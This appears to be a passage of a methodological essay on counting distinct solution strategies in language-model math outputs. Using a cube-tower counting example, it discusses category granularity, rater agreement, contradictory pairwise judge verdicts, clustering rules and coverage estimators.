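- one, if the categories are branches of mathematics, since all five solutions are combinatorics;
- two, if they are Yang and colleagues' families;
- four, if each counting technique is separate, with only B and C together.

All three counts are correct at their own level. "Do B and F use the same strategy?" has no answer until somebody chooses one.

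### The levels researchers use

The three respects that Lee and colleagues list are broad enough to separate B from F, but their judge's rule to merge when in doubt makes it less likely to do so. The human annotators were asked whether two solutions used the same "high-level mathematical approach", which also favours merging but leaves each person to decide what counts as high-level. The judge also considers whether one sentence explains why both solutions work, which similarly leaves it to decide how general that sentence can be. "Count the arrangements, allowing for repeated colours" covers every solution to the cubes problem, while "split the towers by the unused cube" covers only a few.

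Yang and colleagues set the fineness of the categories separately for each problem, through the list of families and the notes on what is equivalent. They also revised some families after finding distinctions or equivalences in the models' solutions that the coders had missed. That is sensible, but the human list was therefore not entirely fixed before they compared the models with it.

A much finer scheme comes from Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, who use an LLM judge's groups to reward a model for varied solutions. The judge considers two things:

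- the macro-strategy, or overall conceptual framework, such as recursion as opposed to an infinite series;
- the micro-strategy, or the method used at key intermediate steps, such as squaring both sides to remove absolute values instead of splitting into cases.

Two solutions belong together only if they share the macro-strategy and also the micro-strategy at every key step.

The phrase "every key step" makes this rule strict, and stricter for long solutions than for short ones. Suppose two solutions match, but at each key step a rater has a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there. She would wrongly separate 5% of such pairs if only one decisive step mattered, and 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% if six steps did. Two such raters, judging independently, would agree on about 90% of the pairs with one step and 61% with six.

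The judge's prompt doesn't clearly separate macro-strategies from micro-strategies. One of its two worked examples asks for the smallest x with |5x − 1| = |3x + 2|. The example sorts the valid attempts into three groups, according to whether they split the equation into plus and minus cases, test intervals of the number line, or square both sides. The prompt's definition treats splitting into cases and squaring as alternative micro-strategies, but the example gives them different macro-strategies as well. Either reading gives the same three groups, but a count of macro-strategies alone could be two or three.

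The other example asks for the least common multiple of 72 and 96. One response takes the highest power of each prime, and another combines two lists of prime factors. The expected output puts them in one group, although a strict reader could say they use different methods at a key step. Neither example has two solutions with the same macro-strategy but different micro-strategies, so the examples don't show the judge how to apply the finer half of the rule. When Orney and colleagues plot the number of groups during training, they describe them as groups of "high-level" strategies, which a reader could easily take to mean something as broad as Yang and colleagues' families.

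Asano and colleagues coded the formula behind each solution, which gave the waterproof-paint problem five codes. Four rely on a constant ratio of area to paint and differ in where the ratio comes from or how the student writes it. The fifth adds the 3 square inches covered by one more ounce to the 6 already covered. Most mathematicians would probably see at most two strategies. By this count, the students found an average of 2.69 solutions per problem or step, almost the same as the 2.71 families per contest problem in Yang and colleagues' list. These similar averages don't show that the ratio problems and the contest problems offer equally varied strategies.

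Formula codes can group solutions that use different ideas as well as separate solutions that share one, so they are not simply finer than the other codes. Call the second piece of casework from earlier B′. It uses the same idea as B but a different formula, since it counts each case by choosing positions. When the unused cube is red, there are 8 places for the red cube and then 35 ways to place the blue ones, which gives 8 × 35 = 280 towers. **Solution G** reaches the same formula as A by a different idea. It numbers all nine cubes, which gives 9 × 8 × … × 2 = 362,880 towers of eight, and divides by 288 because each colour pattern appears that many times.

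| Scheme | B and B′ | B and F | A and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' judge | Same | Different | Probably different |
| Yang and colleagues' families | Same | Same | Probably different |
| Orney and colleagues' groups | Probably different | Different | Different |
| Codes by formula, as in Asano and colleagues | Different | Different | Same |

Only Yang and colleagues' judgment on B and F is published. The other entries in the table come from applying each scheme's wording to the cubes, and some are debatable. But if the last row is roughly right, merging formula codes cannot produce the strategy families, because each scheme groups together some solutions that the other separates.

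### Local and global labels

A global label such as "casework" would mean the same thing in every problem, unlike Yang and colleagues' local labels, so researchers could ask whether a model relies on casework too often. But one label can cover quite different ideas, even within a single problem.

Suppose another solver splits the cube towers by the colour of the bottom cube. If it is red, then 1 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes remain for the other seven positions, with one left over. This is a smaller version of the original problem, and its answer is 280. A blue bottom gives 420 and a green one 560. Like B, this solution uses casework by colour and gets the same three numbers, but its 280 towers are those with a red cube at the bottom rather than those with a red cube missing. The method is also recursive, and Lee and colleagues' prompt lists an explicit formula and a recurrence as different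 structures. A global label would group the two solutions together, but a coder looking only at this problem would have good reason to separate them.

Local labels have a drawback too, because one problem's families may be much broader than another's. Yang and colleagues warn against treating raw counts from their five areas of mathematics as interchangeable. The models found 1.05 new strategies per problem in combinatorics but only 0.21 in algebra. The models may be more inventive in combinatorics, the human list may have more gaps there, or the coders may have drawn narrower families. If the coders had accepted F as new, the combinatorics figure would have been higher.

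A two-part label, such as "casework: by unused cube", would keep both kinds of information.

### Eight solutions at three levels

To see what the level does to the statistics, imagine that two raters code A, B, B′, C, D, E, F and G with a shared list. D is the solution that counts one of B's cases and gets the total by symmetry. The list has two broad categories:

- N treats the nine cubes as a whole. N1 matches towers with arrangements of nine, N2 numbers the cubes and divides, and N3 uses symmetry among the cubes.
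- S sorts towers by the number of cubes of each colour. S1 takes cases by the unused cube, S2 uses a generating function, and S3 uses inclusion–exclusion.

S1 divides again into S1a (a factorial formula for every case), S1b (choosing positions) and S1c (one case, then scaling up). The other middle categories have no subdivisions.

| Solution | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Finest level at which they agree |
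|---|---|---|---|
| A | N1 | N1 | Fine |
| B | S1a | S1a | Fine |
| B′ | S1b | S1a | Middle |
| C | S1a | S1a | Fine |
| D | S1c | N3 | None |
| E | S2 | S1a | Broad |
| F | S3 | S3 | Fine |
| G | N2 | N1 | Broad |

Each rater chooses one code per solution, and dropping the code's last letter or digit gives the broader levels. One can compare raters by whether they gave a solution the same code or by whether they gave the same verdict on each of the 28 pairs.

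| Level | Strategies counted (Rater 1, Rater 2) | Same code | Kappa for codes | Same verdict on pairs | Kappa for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2, 2 | 7 of 8 (88%) | 0.71 | 21 of 28 (75%) | 0.51 |
| Middle | 5, 4 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 0.47 | 21 of 28 (75%) | 0.30 |
| Fine | 7, 4 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 0.40 | 22 of 28 (79%) | 0.20 |

Agreement on codes cannot rise as nested categories become finer, because raters who choose the same fine code also agree at every broader level. Agreement on pairs can rise, because with fine categories both raters label most pairs "different" and so often agree by default. Here percent agreement on pairs rises slightly from the broad to the fine level, while kappa falls by more than half.

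Kappa need not always fall. Merging the four ratio-based codes for the paint problem would put every student solution in the final labels into one category. Two coders who used only that category would agree 100% of the time, even if they never read the solutions, and kappa would be undefined (0/0). Very broad categories can therefore produce perfect agreement without showing whether coders can tell strategies apart.

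Disagreements can also disappear at a finer level. One rater sees D as casework and the other sees it as symmetry among nine cubes, but at the fine level both put D in a group by itself, so they agree on every pair that includes D.

The raters still disagree on six pairs at the fine level, and each time Rater 2 says "same" and Rater 1 says "different". Each of Rater 1's groups fits inside one of Rater 2's. Both raters are consistent, and the low kappa of 0.20 comes entirely from Rater 1 splitting more finely. If Rater 1 judged the pairs at the broad level one day and at the fine level the next, she would agree with herself on only 13 of the 28, for an even lower kappa of 0.05, even though her view of the mathematics had not changed.

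The direction of disagreements is worth checking before attributing them to careless raters. If nearly all of them go one way, the raters probably need to agree on how fine the categories should be. If they go both ways, as they do at the middle level here (three one way and four the other), a stricter or looser rule for merging won't fix them.

Real judges may differ in more than how finely they split strategies. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 count strategies for the same models. For Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.2 counted 2.30 distinct strategies per 16 correct solutions and Claude 2.13. For a version trained to vary its text, GPT-5.2 counted 1.52 and Claude 1.76. If the only difference were that GPT-5.2 split strategies more finely, its count should have been higher both times. The two judges seem to draw boundaries in different places, even with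 the same written definition.

### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats the dispute over B′, which concerns a detail, as harshly as the one over D. Weighted kappa instead gives each disagreement a distance. For the cubes, the distance could be 0 for the same fine code, 1 if only the fine level differs, 2 if the middle level differs too, and 3 if the raters disagree even at the broad level. Then

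κ_w = 1 − D₀/Dₑ,

where D₀ is the average distance between the raters' codes and Dₑ is the average expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each code.

The eight solutions have distances of 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 2, 0 and 2, so the mean distance D₀ is 8/8 = 1.00. The mean distance across all 64 pairings of a Rater 1 code with a Rater 2 code is Dₑ = 126/64 = 1.97. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1.00/1.97 = 0.49, compared with 0.40 for ordinary kappa on the fine codes.

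Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but calculates chance disagreement, Dₑ, from all the raters' codes pooled. With the distances above, Dₑ becomes 2.03 and alpha is 0.51. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters and with missing labels, which would suit a study like Lee and colleagues', in which each annotator saw only a few of the pairs.

However, near misses can't get partial credit if annotators can only answer "same" or "different". They would need at least one answer in between, such as "same idea, different execution", like the minor distinctions in Leikin's scoring. Clusterings without shared category names pose a similar problem, because nobody has specified how far apart two groups are.

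Researchers also have to choose the distances, and their choice can change weighted kappa a lot. For the cubes, it is 0.71 if only broad disagreements count and 0.40 if all disagreements count equally. Researchers should therefore choose the distances before they see the labels. Even then, a good weighted kappa doesn't make a fine-grained count reliable, because one rater still found seven strategies and the other found four.

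### Reporting more than one level

A simpler option is to report the count and the agreement at each level. Raters would record the finest codes they can apply, and the researchers would merge them into broader ones afterwards. If raters recorded only broad labels, someone would have to reread the solutions to recover the finer distinctions.

This would show whether a comparison between models depends on the level. Suppose model X produces B, B′, C and D, while model Y produces A and B. By Rater 1's codes, X has three strategies at the fine level and Y has two. At the middle and broad levels, X has one and Y still has two. X is therefore more varied than Y only if different ways of carrying out casework count as different strategies. If Y had more strategies at all three levels, the choice of level would matter much less.

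Nested codes would also help show how much finer categories reduce agreement in practice. The published kappas seem to fit the pattern in the cubes example, with 0.865 for Yang and colleagues' broad families and 0.491 for Asano and colleagues' formulas. But neither they nor Lee, Orney and their colleagues report agreement for the same raters on the same solutions at two levels, so the effect of granularity can't be separated from the effects of the material, the task and the raters. As a first test, one could merge related formulas in Asano and colleagues' two sets of labels and recalculate kappa without recoding the solutions.

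## What happens when pairwise verdicts contradict one another?

Counting strategies requires sorting solutions into groups, and pairwise verdicts do not always allow that. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong in one group, so A must also match C, a property called transitivity. A judge that compares each pair separately may still decide that A and C differ, because it does not take its other verdicts into account. Sorting the solutions then requires a rule for resolving the contradictions, and different rules can give different numbers of strategies.

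Pairwise verdicts on three solutions contradict one another only when two are "same" and one is "different". Three "same" verdicts mean the solutions use one strategy, one "same" verdict means they use two strategies, and three "different" verdicts mean they use three.

### Where contradictions come from

Some contradictions are random errors. A judge might call B and C the same on one run and different on the next. Taking the majority of three verdicts would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8% if the errors were independent, but a judge that misreads a solution once may well misread it again.

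A cut-off on graded similarity can also cause contradictions, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Among the solutions to the cubes problem, B′ has the same cases as B but counts each one by choosing positions, and C has the same cases but writes them as triples (r, b, g). B′ and C each differ from B in one way and from each other in two. A judge that tolerates one difference but not two will match B with both but call B′ and C different. A distance threshold on embeddings can produce the same contradiction.

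The remaining cause of contradictions is a solution that combines two strategies. Solution D starts with one of the cases from solution B but finishes with a symmetry among all nine cubes, much like the one that lets solution G divide by 288. A judge could reasonably match D with both B and G, although B and G have little in common.

Repeating a comparison tends to remove only the judge's random errors. *Query-Efficient Correlation Clustering with Noisy Oracle* (2024) draws a related distinction between mathematical problems where a true grouping exists but the answers about it are noisy, and those where the similarities themselves may be inconsistent, so there may be no true grouping to recover. Strategy verdicts probably involve both noisy answers and inconsistent similarities.

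### What a contradiction rate reveals

Suppose that a true grouping exists and that each verdict is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a contradiction depends on how many strategies the three solutions use:

- If all three share a strategy, exactly one error produces a contradiction, with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 24.3%.
- If two share a strategy, a contradiction arises when one of the two "different" verdicts flips alone (2 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 16.2%) or when all three verdicts flip (0.1³ = 0.1%), which makes 16.3%.
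- If none share a strategy, exactly two verdicts have to flip, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%.

| Strategies among the three solutions | All verdicts right | Contradictory | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 16.3% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 24.4% |

Contradictions expose false splits much better than false merges. If a judge wrongly calls one pair "different" among three solutions that share a strategy, the verdicts always contradict one another. But if it wrongly calls one pair "same" among three solutions with different strategies, the verdicts are consistent with two matching solutions and one that differs.

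The observed rate of contradictory triples still gives a lower bound on the judge's error rate, without any human labels. Every contradictory triple contains at least one wrong verdict, and among n solutions each verdict belongs to n − 2 triples. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore at least a third of the share of contradictory triples. If 84 of the 560 triples among 16 solutions are contradictory (15%), at least 6 of the 120 verdicts are wrong (5%). This bound holds even if the errors are not independent.

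Estimating the error rate is harder because the estimate depends on the mix of strategies, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. A contradiction rate of 5% implies an error rate of about 1.7% if all the solutions share one strategy, but about 14% if they all use different ones.

A contradiction rate of zero is little evidence that a judge can tell strategies apart. A judge that always answers "same" never contradicts itself, and neither does one that sorts solutions only by whether they contain a factorial sign.

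### Measured rates

Few published studies report how often same-strategy verdicts contradict one another. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the closest figures, from LLMs comparing the quality of answers to general questions. The judge could prefer either answer or declare a tie. Ties can contradict one another as "same" verdicts can, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C. GPT-4o's verdicts were inconsistent in 11.7% of groups of four answers and 24.3% of groups of five. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 32.4% and 54.7%.

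In these rates, a group counts as inconsistent if the verdicts on any three of its answers are inconsistent. A group of four contains four triples, so GPT-4o's 11.7% means that between 2.9% and 11.7% of triples were inconsistent. The rates also include contradictory preferences, although Wang and colleagues attribute most of the inconsistencies to ties.

The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its two answers differed, so some of those ties were not judgments of equality. When they instead added up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders and chose the most likely outcome, GPT-4o's rate for groups of four fell from 11.7% to 2.8%. For same-strategy verdicts collected in both orders, averaging the two probabilities of "same" is likewise better than recording a changed answer as "same", but applying a cut-off to the average can still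 produce contradictions.

Non-transitive preferences are a different problem, in which a judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were generally less transitive when the models it compared were closer in quality. This finding doesn't apply directly to strategy counts, since preferring one solution to another doesn't show whether they use the same strategy.

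*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four LLMs compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Preference cycles were rare overall, but depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one. In the worst case, 17 of a document's 56 triples formed cycles. If contradictory strategy verdicts cluster in the same way, an average over all problems will hide the few problems whose counts are least reliable, which suggests reporting contradictions for each problem as well.

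### Five solutions and four kinds of rule

Suppose a judge compares B, B′, C, D and G and gives these ten verdicts:

- "Same" for B and B′, B and C, D and B, D and B′, D and C, and D and G.
- "Different" for B′ and C, G and B, G and B′, and G and C.

Five of the ten triples are contradictory, and D is in four of them, so D may combine two strategies. If a true grouping exists, at least two verdicts must be wrong, because each verdict belongs to only three triples and one error can't account for all five contradictions.

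**Transitive closure**, the simplest rule, groups two solutions together if any chain of "same" verdicts joins them. Here B, B′ and C all connect to D, and D connects to G, so the rule counts all five as one strategy. The single "same" verdict on D and G overrides three verdicts that G differs from B, B′ and C. Wrong merges become more likely as groups grow. Two groups of eight solutions have 64 pairs between them, and if the judge wrongly calls each pair "same" 1% of the time, independently, the rule has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of merging them.

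Some programs assume transitivity to ask fewer questions. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a program matching database records can infer r₁ = r₃ without checking once it has decided that r₁ = r₂ and r₂ = r₃. It can also infer r₁ ≠ r₃ from r₁ = r₂ and r₂ ≠ r₃. With the verdicts above, a program that asks about B and D and then about D and G infers that B and G match. If it asks about B and G instead of D and G, it infers that D and G differ. In both cases it never discovers the contradiction.

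*TransClean* (De Meer Pardo, Braschler and colleagues, 2025) uses the skipped questions as a test. After linking records into groups, the method runs the matching program on pairs within each group that are not directly linked. A "no match" verdict suggests that the group contains a false link. The method then looks for the smallest set of links whose removal would split the group, and checks those links early on. For the cubes, that set is only the link between D and G. The matching programs in the study were not LLM judges, but the test would work for any source of pairwise verdicts.

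**Comparing with one representative.** The program that Sun and colleagues use puts each solution in the first group whose first member matches it. The result depends on the order:

- If D comes first, everything matches it and there is one strategy.
- If B comes first, B′, C and D join it, G starts its own group, and there are two.
- If C, B′ and G come first in that order, each starts a group. B and D then both join C, and there are three.

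Of the 120 possible orders, 24 give one strategy, 32 give two and 64 give three. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses an equivalent rule to group model responses by meaning, and explicitly assumes that sameness is transitive. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) groups answers to a question somewhat less arbitrarily. It processes the most probable answers first and adds each new one to the group whose representative it matches best, rather than to the first group that matches. But it also assumes transitivity within a group, and if a hybrid came first, every other solution would still join its group. *Information-Theoretic Active Correlation Clustering* (2024) calls related methods "pivot-based" and warns that they do very poorly when a program has to choose which pairs to ask about and the answers it gets are noisy.

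**Average and complete linkage** join the closest groups step by step. With yes-or-no verdicts, the distance between two solutions is 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". Complete linkage at a cut-off below 1 joins two groups only if every pair between them has the verdict "same". Since B′, C and G all differ from one another, it always finds three strategies here.

Average linkage with a cut-off of 0.5 joins two groups if more than half of the pairs between them are "same". Six pairs start at distance 0, so the program has to break ties. If it joins D with B first, B′ and C follow. G matches only one of those four solutions and stays separate, giving two strategies. If the program joins D with G first, and then B with B′, exactly half of the pairs between any two groups match, so it stops at {D, G}, {B, B′} and {C}, giving three strategies. Programs often break ties by input order, so the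 number of strategies may depend on that order too. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers would remove most ties.

**Correlation clustering.** This rule considers all the verdicts together and looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest of them. Its cost is

number of "same" pairs placed apart + number of "different" pairs placed together.

Bansal, Blum and Chawla introduced the problem for grouping documents, according to *A Note on the Inapproximability of Correlation Clustering* (2007). It does not require a preset number of groups or starting order. For the cubes, the best grouping is {B, B′, C, D} and {G}. It overrides two verdicts, by putting B′ with C and separating D from G, while every other grouping overrides at least three.

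| Rule | Grouping | Strategies counted | Verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive closure | {B, B′, C, D, G} | 1 | 4 |
| Representative, D first | {B, B′, C, D, G} | 1 | 4 |
| Representative, B first | {B, B′, C, D}, {G} | 2 | 2 |
| Representative, C, B′ and G first | {B, C, D}, {B′}, {G} | 3 | 3 |
| Average linkage, D joined with B first | {B, B′, C, D}, {G} | 2 | 2 |
| Average linkage, D joined with G first | {D, G}, {B, B′}, {C} | 3 | 4 |
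| Complete linkage, one possible result | {B, B′, D}, {C}, {G} | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation clustering | {B, B′, C, D}, {G} | 2 | 2 |

### The limits of correlation clustering

Five solutions can be grouped in only 52 ways, so a program can try them all. Sixteen can be grouped in about 10 billion ways, and 64 in about 10⁶⁵. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly for every large set, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Optimisation software can still often find the best grouping for sets as small as 16.

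For larger sets, *Four Algorithms for Correlation Clustering* (2022) lists a fast method that is guaranteed to override at most 2.06 times as many verdicts as the best grouping, if the judge has compared every pair. When some comparisons are missing, the paper lists a guarantee that weakens as the number of solutions grows.

However, the guarantee covers only the number of overridden verdicts, so the number of strategies can still vary. The best grouping for the cubes overrides two verdicts, so a method with a factor of 2.06 may override up to four. Groupings with one, two and three strategies all fall within that limit.

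The best argument for correlation clustering is that it finds the most probable grouping under simple assumptions: every verdict is equally likely to be wrong, the errors are independent, and no grouping is likelier than another beforehand. With 10% errors, each extra overridden verdict makes a grouping nine times less likely. Real judges may not fit these assumptions. If a judge makes false splits at rate s and false merges at rate m, the cost of overriding a verdict should be

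- log((1 − s)/m) for a "same" verdict;
- log((1 − m)/s) for a "different" verdict.

For a judge with s = 5% and m = 30%, the penalty for overriding "different" should be 2.3 times the penalty for overriding "same". The lowest-penalty grouping of the cube solutions then has three strategies instead of two, because the penalty for keeping B′ and C together is now too high. So applying even this rule requires some knowledge of the judge's errors.

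Correlation clustering is still the most sensible default if the judge has compared every pair, since it uses all the verdicts and shows how many it overrides. But it doesn't settle how to group a real hybrid. If D may belong to two groups, {B, B′, C, D} and {D, G} match nine of the ten verdicts, and the count is still two. Under a definition like Yang and colleagues', which relies on a single decisive move, someone has to choose which of D's two ideas is decisive.

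### Judges that group solutions in one pass

A judge that receives all the solutions and returns a list of groups avoids visible contradictions. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) instructs its judge to assign every solution to exactly one group, then converts the answer into one number per solution. If a solution resembles those in two groups, the output shows it in only one, with no sign that it also resembled the other. The judge chooses between the groups by an unstated rule, which may change with the order of the solutions or from one run to the next.

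Summarising the solutions first hides the problem further. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) finds that short summaries of the core method make an LLM's clustering significantly more consistent. This consistency is useful, but the prompt asks for the central idea that makes a solution work, so a summary of D might mention only the unused cube or only the symmetry. Either summary would be easy to group, but the summarising model would in effect have decided where D belongs before the clustering judge saw it.

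Even a valid clustering may contain a group that isn't a strategy. Orney and colleagues used a judge that puts spurious responses in a special group numbered 100. The responses in that group don't share a method, so a researcher has to leave it out when counting strategies.

Having a second judge cluster the same material can expose the hidden uncertainty. Yeo and colleagues did this for 123 contest problems, with 32 responses from each of seven training methods. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each grouped the same summaries of these responses, and their mean adjusted Rand index was 0.72. The judges agreed far more than chance would predict, but they still disagreed enough to matter for a count. Because both judges read the same summaries, the index also doesn't reflect any errors in them.

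Running one judge several times on shuffled solutions would show how consistent its groupings are. If it groups B and C together in all ten runs but includes D in only six, its placement of D is inconsistent. A researcher could report the range of counts over those runs.

### Clustering 64 solutions in two rounds

Lee and colleagues' judge first clusters solutions in chunks of at most eight, then clusters one representative from each resulting group. Every other solution joins its representative's final cluster. This combines one-pass clustering with the representative rule, so it can have the problems of both.

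With 64 solutions, the eight chunks contain 8 × 28 = 224 of the 2,016 pairs. If the judge finds two groups in every chunk, the second round has 16 representatives and 120 pairs, eight of which were already together in the first round. The judge therefore considers only 336 pairs (17%) side by side, and the procedure infers the rest by assuming transitivity.

The number of strategies counted can depend on which solution represents each group. Suppose the judge puts B, B′, C and D from one chunk in a single group, and another chunk contains G. If B represents the group, the judge will probably keep G separate in the second round, giving two strategies. If D represents it, the judge may match D with G, which merges all five solutions into one strategy. An error about one representative can therefore move up to eight solutions at once.

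A judge might also draw finer distinctions in a chunk where all eight solutions are casework than in one that mixes casework with bijections. The second round could correct this, since the judge then compares representatives from every chunk, but the task is harder than in the first round. Lee and colleagues do not split the representatives into chunks, so the limit of eight solutions doesn't apply in this round, which determines the final number of strategies. With three groups per chunk, the judge would have to sort 24 solutions at once.

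The judge's 85% agreement with human labels was measured on pairs, so it does not test this procedure. Two solutions can be grouped in only two ways, whereas eight can be grouped in 4,140. Pairs never require a second round, and they don't show what the judge does with a solution that resembles two groups. The 80 labelled pairs could also reveal few contradictions. Each problem has four labelled pairs, which cover at most one set of three solutions completely, so there are at most 20 such sets in total.

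A better test would compare the judge's groups with groups made by people. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) does this for answers to questions, grouped by meaning. One of its measures is the Fowlkes–Mallows index, the geometric mean of pairwise precision and recall. The paper reports results separately for questions on which people found one meaning and those on which they found several. Separating results this way would also be valuable for strategies, because when people find only one strategy, no false merge is possible and a judge that always merges gets a perfect score.

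For mathematics, two experts could each sort 16 solutions to each of 20 problems. Each expert would then sort 320 solutions instead of judging 2,400 pairs. To test the second round, the program could cluster the same solutions several times with different chunks and representatives. If the number of clusters for a problem varies between two and four, the procedure has added uncertainty that pairwise accuracy does not measure.

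## How do judging errors change the number of strategies counted?

False splits raise a strategy count and false merges lower it. In general these effects don't cancel, even roughly, because the size of each depends on how many strategies a model uses and how evenly it uses them. The first few calculations below illustrate this with invented error rates and treat errors as independent, which real errors often aren't.

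### Too many strategies or too few

Suppose a model solves the cubes problem 16 times, always by casework, and for each solution the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly putting it in its own group. On average this creates 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 false strategies, so the judge counts 1.8 strategies instead of 1. Yet the judge is right about roughly 90% of pairs (0.95²), which would be a respectable score in most tests of judges.

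Suppose the model uses casework eight times and the bijection eight times, and a program groups the solutions by transitive closure. A single false match among the 64 pairs with different strategies joins the two groups. If the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly matching each of these pairs, independently of the others, the groups merge with probability 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ = 73%. The average number of strategies counted then falls from 2 to 1.27.

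A judge could make both kinds of error. Say it first sets apart 5% of the solutions, then makes 2% false matches among the rest:

| Strategies actually used | Solutions per strategy | Average number counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.4 |

The errors nearly cancel for a model with two strategies, but only by coincidence. With one strategy, there is nothing to merge, so the only errors are false splits. A model with two strategies therefore appears only 17% more varied than a model with one, although it is twice as varied. With four strategies, false merges outweigh false splits because there are more groups to merge.

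A larger sample can make the raw count less accurate. If 64 solutions all use casework, the same 5% error rate creates 3.2 false strategies on average instead of 0.8. If two strategies have 32 solutions each, any of 1,024 pairs could falsely connect them, so the two strategies will almost certainly be counted as one.

### Why most "different" verdicts can be wrong

Models often repeat one strategy, so most pairs of solutions match. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs match, and the judge labels 85% of the matching pairs and 85% of the non-matching pairs correctly. It correctly calls 85 of the 100 non-matching pairs "different", but it also calls 135 of the 900 matching pairs "different". Only 85 of its 220 "different" verdicts (39%) are correct.

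These numbers are plausible. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each matched 85% of the final labels in the study by Lee and colleagues, but half of the pairs in that test had different strategies. On such a balanced set, a judge that is right on 85% of matching pairs and 85% of differing pairs is also right in 85% of its "different" verdicts. That share is much lower for fifteen solutions by casework and one by the bijection, where 87.5% of pairs match. If the judge's accuracy were 97%, about what GPT-5.2 achieved on the undisputed pairs, 78% of its "different" verdicts would be correct in the example with 1,000 pairs.

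The judge in the example calls 22% of pairs "different" when only 10% are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for this bias. They apply it to the share of answers that a judge marks as correct, but it works equally well for pairs of solutions. If θ is the true share of pairs with different strategies, s the false-split rate and m the false-merge rate, the judge will on average report a share of

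θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)s.

This is too high when θ is below s/(s + m) and too low when θ is above it. That threshold is 50% if the false split and false merge rates are both 15%, and 14% if they are 5% and 30%. Telling a judge to merge when in doubt presumably moves it towards the second case, in which it understates the diversity of all but the most repetitive models.

The share of pairs a judge gets wrong doesn't determine the error in its strategy count. If a judge splits 16 solutions that use the same strategy into two groups of eight, it gets 64 pairs wrong and counts one strategy too many. If it keeps 13 together and puts each of the other three in its own group, it gets only 42 pairs wrong but counts three strategies too many. Each mistaken group adds one to the count regardless of its size, but larger mistaken groups produce more wrong pairs.

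### Estimating coverage

The number of strategies found also depends on how many solutions the judge is given. To make comparisons fair, Lee and colleagues report coverage for a fixed number of solutions, N, which they call cov@N. They sample 64 solutions to each problem, keep the M correct ones, and have the judge cluster those once. They then average the number of groups over every possible selection of N of the M solutions.

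This takes a single formula. If group i has nᵢ members, a selection misses it only when all N solutions come from the M − nᵢ others. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, this happens with probability C(M − nᵢ, N)/C(M, N). Adding up the chances that each group appears gives

cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N)/C(M, N)].

Suppose a judge sorts six solutions to the cubes problem into casework (four), the bijection (one) and inclusion–exclusion (one), and N is 3. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to select three solutions. Only two solutions aren't casework, so every selection includes casework, which contributes 1. The bijection is missing from C(5, 3) = 10 of the 20 selections and contributes 0.5, as does inclusion–exclusion. Coverage is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. If each strategy had two solutions, each would contribute 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, and coverage would be 2.4. Coverage is therefore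 higher when a model uses its strategies more evenly, as well as when it has more of them.

The estimator is unbiased for a given way of assigning solutions to strategies. If researchers sampled new solutions many times and assigned them by the same rule, the estimates would average to the expected number of groups. But the formula uses only group sizes, so the estimate doesn't show whether the groups are right. If inclusion–exclusion is casework, as it is in Yang and colleagues' notes, the group sizes should be five and one, and coverage should be 1.5 rather than 2.0.

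With coverage, the error from false splits does not grow with the sample size. With 64 correct solutions and N = 16, a solution in a group of its own adds 16/64 = 0.25 to coverage. If the judge wrongly puts 5% of the solutions in groups of their own, this adds 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8 extra strategies, the same as for a sample of 16. Sampling more solutions makes the estimate steadier but does not change this bias.

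The estimate also differs from the definition because the judge clusters all M solutions, rather than only N, before the formula samples from the result. The two agree only if the judge would group solutions the same way in a set of 16 as in a set of 64. Larger sets require two rounds of clustering, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### Changing the judge

Lee and colleagues used two judges to measure coverage for five versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The first is the base model, before reinforcement learning. The second was trained with GRPO, a standard method, with a reward only for correct answers. The other three also received a diversity reward. DQO rewards solutions whose embeddings lie far apart, DIVER-TD rewards differences in text, and DIVER-ED rewards equations that the model's other solutions don't contain.

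| Version | cov@16, GPT-5.2 | cov@16, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude minus GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.302 | 2.129 | −0.173 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.791 | +0.005 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.766 | −0.087 |
| DIVER-TD | 1.519 | 1.756 | +0.237 |
| DIVER-ED | 1.884 | 1.712 | −0.172 |

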